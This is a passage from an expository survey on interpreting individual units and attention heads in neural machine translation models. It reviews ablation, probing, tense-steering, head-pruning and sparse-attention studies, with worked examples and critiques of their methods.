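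Training 18 models takes a lot of compute, but Bau and colleagues found that saved copies of a single model from different stages of its training give a similar ranking. For one English-Spanish model, 34 of the top 50 units by MaxCorr were the same whether they compared it with its own earlier versions or with other models. Two random sets of 50 out of 500 would share about five. Researchers have since applied the approach to transformers. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* pairs transformer units that are each other's closest match by Pearson correlation, and *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracks how shared units emerge during training.

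### Removing the top-ranked units

A unit could reappear across models without being useful, for instance because all the models learn the same irrelevant regularity in English. Bau and colleagues tested for this by erasure. They ran the encoder as usual, then set chosen units to zero at every source word before the decoder translated. This left the encoder's own processing intact, so any drop in translation quality came from the decoder losing access to those units.

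In an English-Spanish model, zeroing the top 50 of the 500 units lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3. The pattern was similar for MaxCorr, MinCorr and LinReg, and removing top units also did more damage than removing bottom units in the other language pairs. Translation was even more sensitive to the SVCCA directions, where removing the top five (1 percent) lowered BLEU by 15 points.

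In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, a companion study by largely the same team, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2019) ranked the units of a German-English model by MaxCorr, which compares units across models, and by two single-model statistics, variance and distance from the mean. The top 50 units by MaxCorr had less than 10 percent in common with the top 50 of either single-model ranking, and removing them did more damage than removing units from either end of those rankings. This is evidence against the possibility that zeroing the top MaxCorr units disturbs the decoder more simply because their activations are larger or more variable. Comparison across models thus finds important units that simple statistics on one model miss.

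The size of the loss is harder to interpret, because it depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation. Dalvi and colleagues show a position unit that is strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Setting such a unit to zero gives every word the value of a word in the middle, so some of the 15 to 20 points may come from giving the decoder false position information.

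### What the top-ranked units track

Bau and colleagues then calculated how much of each top unit's variance is explained by the word's position in the sentence and how much by the word's identity. The table shows how many units or directions in each top ten have more than half their variance explained by one of these properties, in the same English-Spanish model.

| Ranking | Mostly position | Mostly word identity | Neither |
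|---|---|---|---|
| MaxCorr | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| MinCorr | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| LinReg | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| SVCCA | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Position explains 92 percent of the variance in unit 464 and 88 percent in unit 342, the two clearest position units. Bau and colleagues suggest that position is a simple property that a few units can represent, whereas a word carries several kinds of linguistic information. The rankings fit this explanation. Position is a single quantity that increases from left to right, so a unit that tracks it in one model will correlate with a unit that tracks it in any other. Word identity has no natural order, and two models can divide it among their units in different ways, like the information in unit 3 of the invented example. Only a method that combines units will then detect it in both.

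However, Bau and colleagues label 13 of the top 20 units by MinCorr as position units. With this many units dedicated to position, the network could probably lose one and still encode position.

A unit doesn't necessarily distinguish individual words just because word identity explains much of its variance. A unit that is on for every plural noun and off for everything else is almost fully determined by the word, because most word forms are either always plural nouns or never. Word identity explains 84 percent of the variance of one of the top MaxCorr units, but that unit only distinguishes plural nouns from other words, with an F1 score of 0.85.

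The four MaxCorr units in the "neither" column depend on context. One stays active for several words after "and" or "or", and the others respond to the structure of noun phrases. The best noun phrase unit is positive on the first word of a phrase and negative on the rest, so in "Regional Service Centre" it is positive only on "Regional". It classifies words as beginning, inside or outside a noun phrase with 78 percent accuracy. Bau and colleagues found a unit with at least 64 percent accuracy in every translation model.

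For brackets and quotation marks, Bau and colleagues compared the best unit in each of the 15 translation models with the second best. In one English-Russian model, the best unit had an F1 score of 0.81 and the second best only 0.15, so the property was nearly confined to one unit. The best unit scored at least 0.5 in 13 of the 15 models, and in those 13 it was also among the top 40 by MaxCorr. In the other two models it ranked 85th and 228th, and Bau and colleagues had named different units as the best detectors in an earlier version of the paper. When the best and second-best scores are almost equal, the label "bracket unit" is not very informative about the top-ranked unit.

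A unit in an English-Arabic model tracked verb tense with an F1 score of 0.66. It was positive on present-tense verbs such as "recalls" and negative on past-tense verbs such as "published". The models build each word's vector from its letters, so the unit could have relied on endings such as "-ed", but it was also negative on "held". Some of its mistakes do suggest an effect of spelling, since it was weakly positive on plural nouns such as "videos" and "punishments", which end in "-s" as "recalls" does.

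Bau and colleagues looked for this unit's closest match in each of the other models. Counting the original unit, 8 of the 15 units in the translation models were the best tense detector in their own model. The matches were weaker in the Chinese models, perhaps because Chinese does not mark tense explicitly, and weaker still in the auto-encoders. Bau and colleagues conclude that tense units emerge when a network translates and not when it only copies. The closest matches in two of the three auto-encoders have F1 scores of zero, which supports this conclusion. The closest match in the third scores 0.51 and is the best tense detector in that model, so copying can apparently produce a tense unit too.

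A unit in the English-Spanish model offers better evidence that the target language matters. Spanish nouns have grammatical gender, but English nouns do not. The unit is strongly positive on "islands", "activities" and "measures", whose usual Spanish translations are feminine, and strongly negative on "states", "principles" and "aspects", whose usual translations are masculine. The encoder reads only English, so it must have learned the distinction from the error signal passed back from the Spanish output during training.

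Some units would have been hard to find by picking a property first and searching for units that respond to it. One responds only to numbers at the beginning of a sentence, probably because United Nations documents number their paragraphs. Bau and colleagues examined only the top layer, so they may have missed units for simpler properties. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019), in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, trained probes on whole layers and found that the lower layers capture word structure and part of speech better.

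### Changing a unit to change the translation

If a unit tracks tense and the decoder uses it for tense, changing the unit should change the tense of the translation. Bau and colleagues tested this with an English-Spanish model, in five steps:

1. They labelled the words in a set of English sentences and their Spanish translations with the property in question, for example past or present tense.
2. They used alignment software to match each English word to the Spanish word that translates it.
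3. For each encoder unit, they measured how well its activation at the English word predicts the property of the matching Spanish word, and ranked the units by this score.
4. At each English word with, say, past tense, they set the top unit or units to a new value α and let the decoder translate.
5. They labelled and aligned the new translation, and counted a success if the English word now matched a Spanish word with the desired property.

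The paper gives the new value as

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's mean activation for the original property, μ₂ is its mean for the desired one, and β sets the strength of the change. These definitions seem to be the wrong way round. Suppose a unit averages −0.4 on past-tense verbs and 0.4 on present-tense verbs, and the aim is to turn past into present with β = 0.5. The printed definitions give −0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.8, which pushes the unit further towards the past. With the two means swapped, the result is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, which is the intended effect. The printed version gives the same 0.8 for β = −1.5, so the slip needn't have affected the experiment.

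Tense was the easiest property to change, and one unit was enough.

| Result of changing one unit | Past to present (1,225 words) | Present to past (3,235 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Desired tense | 820 (67%) | 1,586 (49%) |
| Original tense | 85 (7%) | 256 (8%) |
| Neither tense | 311 (25%) | 1,363 (42%) |
| Both tenses | 9 (1%) | 30 (1%) |

The translation kept only the original tense in fewer than one case in ten, so changing the unit disrupted the original tense far more reliably than it produced the desired one. The best setting for changing past to present lowered translation quality by about 2 BLEU points.

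The best success rates for number and gender were much lower than for tense, at 37 and 21 percent, even though Bau and colleagues changed the top five units together. Changing more units didn't help. They conjecture that number and gender are more distributed than tense. The low rate for gender could instead reflect a lack of suitable nouns. A Spanish verb has both past and present forms, but most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the decoder can usually change the gender only by choosing a different noun. In one of their examples, the feminine "partes" for "parties" becomes the masculine "partidos", which normally means political parties. The unit for Spanish gender also shows that the encoder has at least one unit largely devoted to the property.

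The success count is also lenient because it requires only a word with the right property, not a correct translation. Bau and colleagues changed one number unit at the word "parties" in "The interested parties", which the model normally translates as "Las partes interesadas". At 0.125 the translation became "La parte interesada", with the article and adjective also made singular. At 0.5 it became "Gran útil", which is singular but means roughly "great useful".

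Some of the tense examples required extreme values. The unit had to be set to −20 to produce the present tense in French and to −50 in Chinese, where the decoder added a marker for an action in progress. But an LSTM's hidden state always lies between −1 and 1. The result at −50 shows that the unit has some connection to tense in the decoder, but not that the connection has much effect at values the encoder can produce. The Russian example is more convincing on this point, because −1 was enough.

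Researchers now usually control tense through directions. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, added tense directions to the residual streams of two transformers with 7 and 8 billion parameters. When the models wrote their own sentences, this produced the intended tense in 94 and 96 percent of cases without degrading the text. When examples in the prompt called for repeating or transforming a given sentence, the best rate was 73 percent. The tasks differ too much to compare these rates directly with the 67 percent from a single LSTM unit. However, context that favours another tense clearly makes control harder, and a translation model always has such context in the source sentence.

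### Finding units with a probe

Dalvi and colleagues also developed a method that starts from labelled properties. They trained a probe on the activations of the whole encoder and used its weights to rank the units. For a word with activations z, the probe gives each label l, such as "noun", a score θₗ · z, where θₗ holds one weight per unit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Dalvi and colleagues chose the weights to minimize the prediction error plus an L1 and an L2 penalty, a combination known as the elastic net:

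λ₁ Σ |θ| + λ₂ Σ θ²

In the two-unit example from the discussion of the sentiment unit, L1 alone gave weights of 1 and 0, and L2 alone gave 0.8 and 0.4. Combining the two penalties in equal strength gives 0.9 and 0.2, so the stronger unit still stands out but the other keeps some weight. This matters when many units are correlated. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that L1 probes select units from correlated clusters, so a selected unit may only represent its cluster.

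Stronger penalties shorten the list of units but reduce accuracy. For English part of speech, Dalvi and colleagues measured 94.0 percent accuracy without penalties, 93.4 percent with both penalties set to 0.00001 (the values they chose), and 82.8 percent with the L1 penalty raised to 0.001.

A probe for many labels has a separate list of weights for each label, and Dalvi and colleagues merge these lists into one ranking of units. For each label, they take the units with the largest absolute weights until these make up a small percentage of the label's total absolute weight. They put all these units at the top of the ranking, then raise the percentage step by step and add the new units below. Suppose "noun" has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on units 7, 2 and 9, and "determiner" has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on units 4 and 7. At 50 percent the method selects units 7 and 4, at 80 percent it adds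 unit 2, and at 100 percent it adds unit 9. If a label depends heavily on one unit, that unit therefore ranks near the top, even if other labels depend on many units.

They applied the probe to translation models between English and French and from German to English, and to LSTM language models trained on the source sentences. As a baseline, they gave each known word its most frequent label and each unknown word the most frequent label overall.

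| Accuracy (%) | Baseline | Translation encoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English part of speech | 91.6 | 93.5 | 92.9 |
| English semantic labels | 84.2 | 90.1 | 86.0 |
| French part of speech | 92.8 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| French word structure | 89.5 | 88.0 | 90.1 |
| German part of speech | 89.3 | 93.6 | 92.3 |
| German word structure | 83.7 | 87.3 | 86.5 |

The probe's margins over the baseline are small, and in two cases it does worse, of which Dalvi and colleagues mention only French part of speech in the language model. For English part of speech, a lookup table of words gets within 2 points of a probe on the full encoder, so the probe could reach most of its accuracy by recognizing individual words. A large weight for "determiner" may mean that a unit tracks determiners as a grammatical class, or that it responds to "the". The semantic labels provide better evidence of something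 beyond word recognition, because the translation encoder removes more than a third of the baseline's errors on them.

Some of the top units respond most strongly to a narrow set of words. For one unit, nine of the top ten words are names of months, and the other is "presidential". For another, the top words include "no", "not", "nothing" and "neither", but also "appeal".

To check the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues kept only the highest- or lowest-ranked units. In one version, they set all other activations to zero and left the probe's weights unchanged. In the other, they trained a new probe on the units they kept. The encoder has about 2,000 units, so 10 percent is about 200. The results for English part of speech in the translation model were as follows:

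| Units kept | Original probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | – |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |

With the original probe, the gap between the top and bottom 10 percent of units is 54 points, but this reflects the probe more than the encoder. Units rank at the bottom because the probe gives them almost no weight, so it must fail when they are its only input. It then scores 15.8 percent, close to the 14.3 percent that Dalvi and colleagues measured when very strong penalties left a probe with no usable weights.

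Retraining reduces the gap to 8.5 points. The 200 units that the original probe used least contain enough information to label four words in five correctly. The original probe made little use of them because other units already supplied that information, the same kind of redundancy that Donnelly and Roegiest found for sentiment. The ranking therefore reflects how convenient a unit is for the probe, and a low-ranked unit can still be informative. But neither retrained probe in the 10 percent comparison beats the 91.6 percent baseline, so the redundant information may be largely word identity.

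After retraining, the gap between the top and bottom 10 percent of units was larger in the language models, averaging 25.5 points over four tasks, against 12.8 points in the translation models. Dalvi and colleagues speculate that translation models distribute information more widely, but they caution that the architectures differ. The translation encoders read in both directions and the language models in only one, so with layers of the same size, 10 percent of a language model's units is half as many as 10 percent of a translation encoder's. One German task, with a gap of 45.5 points, also accounts for much of the difference.

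### Local and distributed properties

Dalvi and colleagues counted how many units it takes to make up 25 percent of a label's total weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives, which are open classes that keep gaining new words, needed several dozen units each. Closed classes, which have a small, fixed set of words, needed far fewer. Question adverbs such as "when" and "where", German postpositions and the full stop took fewer than ten, and the names of months took only a couple. Place names, another open class, were spread very widely across units.

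The counts depend on the penalties and on the choice of 25 percent, but the order of the classes is plausible and may simply reflect how many words each class contains. One or two units can recognize the 12 names of months, but no short list of words covers the nouns. A property can therefore appear local because it applies to few words, even if the network does not represent it as a category. The bracket units are better evidence for a local code of something more abstract, since they respond to arbitrary words depending on their position.

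Some units fall between the local and distributed extremes and serve groups of related labels. Dalvi and colleagues found units shared by all forms of adjectives, and others specific to comparatives or superlatives. The units selected for several finer labels of French future-tense verbs, which differ in person and number, also matched a single unit for the future tense as a whole. A unit that the ranking assigns to several labels may therefore respond to one broader property the labels share, in which case counting labels would make it look more polysemantic than it is.

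The units that best predict a grammatical label are not necessarily the ones translation depends on most. In an English-French model, Dalvi and colleagues removed units according to three rankings: the probe's ranking for part of speech, its ranking for semantic labels, and MaxCorr. Removing the top units in either probe ranking hurt translation more than removing the lowest units by MaxCorr, but less than removing the highest. Removing the top 50 units by MaxCorr, or 2.5 percent of the encoder, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5 points. The two methods do select the same top units for position.

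Ablation can show that a model uses certain units, which correlation cannot, but these experiments show this mainly for groups of units. Both teams removed units cumulatively, so their curves show the effect of removing the twentieth unit only after the first nineteen are gone. This method suits a property such as position, where removing one of many similar units might change nothing. But it doesn't show what any particular unit contributes, and a fall in BLEU doesn't show whether the translation got worse in tense, word order or vocabulary. The tense unit has the most complete evidence of any unit in these studies. It predicts tense, has counterparts in separately trained models, and changes the tense of the translation when researchers change its value.

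## Units and attention heads in transformer translation models

Lakretz and colleagues suspected that LSTMs form dedicated units because carrying information across a sentence is a burden. If so, transformers should need them less, since attention can retrieve the information when it is needed. But the rectifier in a transformer's MLP layers still favours representing information in single units over arbitrary directions.

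The main studies of dedicated translation transformers date from 2019 to 2024. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) write in *The Interlingua Hypothesis* that large language models have recently outperformed strong systems trained specifically to translate. Researchers now study these general models, mostly their attention heads or learned directions rather than their units.

### Units that favour a language

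The last MLP layer is the easiest to interpret. Each unit there adds a fixed vector vᵢ, scaled by its activation aᵢ, to the residual stream. The model then scores every token t in its vocabulary by comparing the stream with an output vector uₜ. Unit i therefore contributes

aᵢ (vᵢ · uₜ)

to the score of token t. The part in brackets depends only on trained weights, so a researcher can list the tokens that a unit promotes or suppresses without running any text through the model.

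In a master's thesis, *Analysis of Neurons in a Transformer Neural Machine Translation Model*, Ruiz Wilson (2024) studied the 4,096 units in the last layer of the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, a multilingual model from Meta. For each unit, Ruiz Wilson calculated which languages the tokens with the highest or lowest values came from. At first almost every unit seemed to belong to English, because 31 percent of the text used for the calculation was English. For example, if a word piece makes up 1 in 1,000 Swahili tokens and 1 in 10,000 English tokens, but Swahili is only 0.5 percent of the text, an occurrence of the piece is still about six times as likely to come from English as from Swahili. Ruiz Wilson corrected for this by calculating as if all 108 languages made up equal shares of the text, and added a second score that gives little weight to pieces found in many languages.

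The unit whose tokens were most concentrated in a few languages favours Bantu languages. Unit 2949 suppresses Serbian, Bosnian and Macedonian tokens. These languages are closely related, but the tokens are also all in Cyrillic, so the unit may track the script rather than the languages. Unit 2088 groups Norwegian with Slovenian, Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian, so it looks polysemantic, although Norwegian could share word pieces with the other four. Unit 2865 suppresses punctuation, so it is easy to interpret even though its tokens are spread almost evenly over the languages.

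The thesis calls the units in this layer highly interpretable, but it presents only these four and doesn't estimate what share of the 4,096 a person could interpret. Ruiz Wilson also didn't change or ablate any unit. The weights show how an active unit affects the output, but not which inputs activate it. A unit that promotes Swahili tokens has no effect on a translation if it stays at zero.

Tan, Wu and Monz (2024), in *Neuron Specialization*, worked from activations instead. They trained a transformer to translate between English and 30 other languages from five families, using 61 million sentence pairs. For each translation direction, they selected units in every MLP layer as follows:

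1. They ran a set of sentences through the model and noted which units rose above zero for at least one token of each sentence.
2. They counted the sentences in which each unit was active.
3. They took the most frequently active units until these made up 95 percent of the total count.

Suppose five units are active in 50, 30, 16, 3 and 1 sentences for Spanish. The method selects the first three, which account for 96 percent of the total. If the counts for Portuguese are 50, 2, 28, 18 and 2, it selects units 1, 3 and 4. Tan and colleagues measure overlap as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either, which here is 2/4, or 0.5.

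In the first decoder layer, target languages from the same family overlapped more than others, even when they use different scripts, like Arabic and Hebrew. Maltese also overlapped with the Romance languages, from which it has borrowed many words. Overlap increased from layer to layer in the encoder and decreased in the decoder. Tan and colleagues suggest that the encoder moves towards meanings shared by all languages, and the decoder moves back towards particular languages.

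They call the selected units "specialized", a loose term given that the 95 percent threshold keeps about three quarters of all units. Two random sets that each contain a share p of the units have an expected overlap of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.6 for three quarters. The trend across layers may partly reflect set size, which grows through the encoder and shrinks through the decoder. If the share rises from 70 to 90 percent, the overlap expected by chance rises from 0.54 to 0.82. The family pattern is harder to explain by set size because it comes from comparing languages within one layer. Since every sentence pair included English, the experiment can't distinguish a unit for Hindi from a unit for translation between English and Hindi.

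Tan and colleagues then continued training the model, but let each translation direction use only its own selected units in the MLP layers. All other weights remained shared. The table shows the change in BLEU, with languages grouped by number of training sentences.

| | 5 million | 1 million | 100,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (BLEU) | 29.9 | 30.6 | 22.4 | 27.7 |
| Selected units | +1.6 | +1.3 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
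| Random 70% of units | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Extra modules for each language pair | +1.1 | +1.0 | +0.4 | +0.8 |

The extra modules increased the number of parameters by 87 percent, while the selected units added none. The comparison with random units shows that the gain depends on which units each direction keeps and doesn't come from further training alone. Activation frequency therefore carries useful information about languages. But this evidence concerns large sets of units and doesn't show that any single unit in the original model served one language.

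### Units in a convolutional translation model

In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) studied a convolutional network without recurrence or attention. Each unit in such a network applies the same filter to every stretch of neighbouring characters, and the stretches get longer in deeper layers. Their translation model, ByteNet, had 15 encoder layers of 1,024 units.

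Each unit's label consists of the three pieces of text that activated it most. The pieces were phrases, words and parts of words from the ten training sentences with the highest average activation for that unit. Each piece was repeated until it was as long as an average sentence, as in "law law law", to test how strongly it activated the unit. One unit in the last layer got the label "what", "who", "where", and another got "sure", "know", "aware". The words in the second label have related meanings but no common spelling, even though the model reads single characters.

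Na and colleagues scored each unit's selectivity as

(μ₊ − μ₋) / (highest activation − lowest activation)

where μ₊ is its mean activation on text containing its three pieces and μ₋ its mean on sentences containing none of them. Scores were highest for the repeated text, which is partly circular because the pieces were chosen for activating the unit in that form. They were lower for ordinary sentences containing the pieces, but still above those for random sentences.

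This is evidence that units are somewhat selective on average, but the method gives every unit three labels whether or not it is selective. One unit labelled "legal", "law" and "legislative" also has "Animal feed must be safe for animal health" among its top sentences. The labels can miss a second meaning, as can the top contexts that Kádár and colleagues collected.

Labels in the first layer were mostly words and parts of words. Phrases became more common by the fifth layer, after which little changed. In a separate network that sorted news articles by topic, the number of units assigned to a concept correlated at 0.73 with the concept's frequency in the training text. Na and colleagues' labels may therefore reflect what is common in the data as much as what the task requires.

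### Attention heads and what survives pruning

An attention head is a coarser component than a unit because it outputs a whole vector (64 numbers in the original transformer). One advantage for interpretation is that its attention weights show which positions it draws on.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied transformers that translate from English into Russian, German and French. Each encoder had six layers of eight heads, 48 in all. They traced the score of each predicted word back through the network to estimate how much each head contributed, and found that a few heads in each layer contributed far more than the rest. Many of these heads had one of three roles.

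Positional heads give their largest weight to the previous or next token at least 90 percent of the time. Syntactic heads point to a grammatically related word, such as from a verb to its subject. A head counted as syntactic only if it was at least 10 percent more accurate than a baseline that always picks the most common relative position. A single head in the first layer had the third role, pointing to rare words. In models trained on film subtitles, it picked out the rarest word in 66 percent of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon one.

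For English to Russian, the best heads compare with the baseline as follows. WMT is a standard collection of translated text.

| From → to | WMT: best head / baseline | Subtitles: best head / baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Verb → subject | 45% / 35% | 77% / 45% |
| Subject → verb | 52% / 35% | 70% / 45% |
| Verb → object | 78% / 41% | 61% / 46% |
| Object → verb | 73% / 41% | 84% / 46% |
| Noun → adjective | 74% / 72% | 81% / 80% |
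| Adjective → noun | 82% / 72% | 81% / 80% |

The results for objects are good evidence of a syntactic role, but those for adjectives mostly aren't, because English adjectives usually come right before their nouns and a positional head would do nearly as well.

To find out which heads the model needs, Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head i by a gate gᵢ and penalized the number of nonzero gates, called the L0 norm. An L1 penalty would not have the same effect, because the network could lower it without removing any heads, by halving a gate and doubling the weights that follow it. But gradient descent can't minimize the L0 norm directly, because each gate's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the gate becomes nonzero.

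They therefore made each gate random during training. One draws a number s between 0 and 1 from a distribution with an adjustable shape, stretches it to a slightly wider range, for example 1.2s − 0.1, and cuts off whatever falls below 0 or above 1. In this example, any s below 0.083 gives a gate of exactly 0, and any s above 0.917 gives exactly 1. The probability of a closed gate changes smoothly with the shape of the distribution, so training can adjust it. The full objective is

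translation loss + λ Σᵢ (1 − P(gᵢ = 0))

The sum is the expected number of open gates. Roughly, a head's gate stays open only if closing it would raise the translation loss by more than λ. By the end of training, almost every gate was fully open or fully closed, so Voita and colleagues could delete the closed heads.

They started from trained models and first pruned only the encoder, keeping the decoder fixed so that it couldn't take over the encoder's functions. Keeping 10 of the 48 encoder heads was enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model on WMT, and keeping 4 was enough to stay within 0.25 on subtitles. They then pruned heads in all three kinds of attention and trained models of the same reduced shapes from scratch.

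| Text | Encoder heads | Decoder heads | Decoder-to-encoder heads | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 48 | 48 | 48 | – | 29.6 |
| WMT | 14 | 31 | 30 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| WMT | 8 | 13 | 15 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| WMT | 5 | 9 | 12 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| Subtitles | 48 | 48 | 48 | – | 32.4 |
| Subtitles | 13 | 17 | 31 | 32.23 | 31.98 |
| Subtitles | 6 | 9 | 13 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

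Removing 118 of the 144 heads lowered BLEU by 0.7 on WMT, and removing 116 lowered it by about 0.1 on subtitles. The pruned models did better than those trained from scratch, so extra heads seem to help a model learn even if it can later do without them.

With 17 encoder heads left, all the roles were still present. When Voita and colleagues pruned further, some positional heads began to follow syntactic relations as well. A shortage of heads thus made some of the remaining ones less selective. This change also shows that the other weights adapted during pruning, so the small loss in BLEU doesn't mean that the deleted heads had been doing nothing. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads at test time, so the other weights could not adapt. They found that many heads made no significant difference and that some layers needed only one.

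*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion theoretically. In its simplified attention model, the network needs about one head for each hidden feature of the data, so about six of eight heads can be removed when there are two features.

### Sparse attention

Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, which makes it harder to say what a head ignores. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, replaced it with entmax, which for scores z gives the weights

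pᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)zᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

where τ is the threshold that makes the weights add up to 1. As α approaches 1, entmax turns into softmax. At α = 2 it is a function called sparsemax, which produces more zeros. For α = 1.5 and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 0.089, and the weights are (1 − 0.089)² = 0.83, (0.5 − 0.089)² = 0.17 and 0.

| Score | Softmax | Entmax, α = 1.5 | Sparsemax |
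|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between softmax and entmax matters more in long sentences. If one word has a score of 4 and 29 others have 0, softmax gives 35 percent of the weight to the 29 irrelevant words, while entmax with α = 1.5 gives them none.

Correia and colleagues let each head learn its own α between 1 and 2. On four translation tasks, BLEU was 0.1 to 0.9 points higher than with softmax, but training ran at three quarters of the speed. The heads also differed more in where they attended. One head with α = 1.91 joined the pieces of split words and kept about 90 percent of its weight within the word, whereas no softmax head exceeded 80 percent. But a head can also have a clear role without a sparse attention function. Another head, which links question words to the question mark, put 99.5 percent of its weight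 on the question mark with α = 1.05, which is almost the same as softmax.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, question whether sparse attention is easier to interpret, because attention weights apply to internal vectors, which mix information from many words. A head that gives all its weight to position 5 may still use information about the rest of the sentence contained in that position's vector. They tested this on three text-classification tasks, using LSTMs and transformers. For each internal vector, they measured how evenly the input words influenced it, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). The averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax and from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparsemax, so sparse attention hardly changed the mixing. As they made attention sparser, the attention weights also agreed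 less with the measured importance of the words.

Meister and colleagues write that sparser attention spreads importance over more input words, but the negative correlations they report imply the opposite under their own definitions. They also note that Treviso and Martins (2020) found sparse attention helpful by another measure.

Their main objection applies to explaining a model's decision by pointing to input words. It matters less for describing what a head does, which was Correia and colleagues' aim. It matters least in the first layer, where the word-joining head is, because attention has not yet mixed information from different words.

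*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made attention sparse in already trained models without raising their prediction loss. The models then used far fewer heads and connections for a given task. According to the paper, these sparse circuits do not fully explain a model's behaviour.

### Translation inside large language models

Some studies of translation in large language models use sparse autoencoders. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) uses them to find directions that start a model translating, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses them to study how a model commits to an output language. Both are motivated by the view that single units tend to mix several concepts, so neither is designed to test whether a unit tracks a language.

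The strongest evidence concerns attention heads. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, translating between English and ten other languages. They gave the models five example translations and a new sentence, with no instruction, and altered the examples in one of two ways. One version used correct translations into a mixture of languages, so the target language was unclear. The other paired each source sentence with an unrelated sentence in the right language, so nothing indicated that the meaning should stay the same.

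For each head, Lasnier and colleagues replaced its output on the spoiled prompt with its average output on good prompts, and measured how much this raised the log-probability of the correct next token. Only 5 to 10 heads, fewer than 1 percent, had a marked effect for each kind of damage, and they were largely the same for all 20 directions. They call the heads that restored the target language "language heads" and those that restored the meaning "translation heads". The top 5 percent of each kind had an overlap of 0.13, by the same measure Tan and colleagues used. The two sets therefore share about a quarter of their members, which is more than chance, since random sets of this size would have an overlap of only about 0.03.

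When Lasnier and colleagues added the average outputs of the top 1 percent of both language heads and translation heads to the residual stream, Gemma-3-12B translated without examples or instructions about as well as it did when told to translate. Using only one kind gave poor results. They also ablated heads while the model had an explicit instruction to translate. Without 1 percent of the language heads, it could no longer keep to the target language when translating from English and mixed several languages in one sentence. Without translation heads, it often repeated the source or translated badly. Removing random heads did much less damage. In translation into English, the output stayed in English whichever heads they removed, probably because English is the model's default.

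The vectors from translation heads also worked when Lasnier and colleagues took them from a different language pair, except with languages the model knows poorly, such as Wolof. Their causal evidence is more complete than that from any of the unit studies of translation transformers, but which heads are identified depends partly on the method. Lasnier and colleagues measured an effect close to zero for the head that an earlier study of single-word translation in Llama-2-7B had ranked as the most important.

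The name "translation head" may also be too narrow. Brinton and colleagues looked for the heads in Llama-3.1-8B that most favour a correct translation over a mismatched one, across 56 directions between eight languages. They found that these heads also strongly affect whether the model produces grammatical text in a single language. They suggest that the model translates by reading the source into a representation shared across languages and then writing from it, as it would in any other task. Consistent with this, one number for each source language and one for each target language explain 93 percent of the variance in Llama's BLEU scores, leaving little of the variance to be explained by components specific to a language pair.

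## Tests of whether an apparently selective unit is real and used

For most of the units described so far, the evidence is a list of top contexts, a score such as F1 or a large weight in a probe. All of these can be misleading. A unit that responds to one property may contribute little to the output, or its apparent meaning may depend on which texts the researcher looked at. A probe may find information that the network doesn't use. A method may also produce equally convincing results for a network that has learned nothing. Some of the clearest tests use image classifiers, where every image has one correct class and the effect of an ablation is easy to measure.

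### Selectivity and importance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the most selective units are also the ones a network needs most. They scored each unit by

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its mean for all other classes. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and a unit that is equally active for all classes scores 0. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's prediction error rose.

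In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage done by removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, selective units again mattered no more than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, and that such units may even harm performance.

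Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places, they removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

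Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less. But it reduced accuracy more for the class most affected by the removal, so the two teams' results are compatible.

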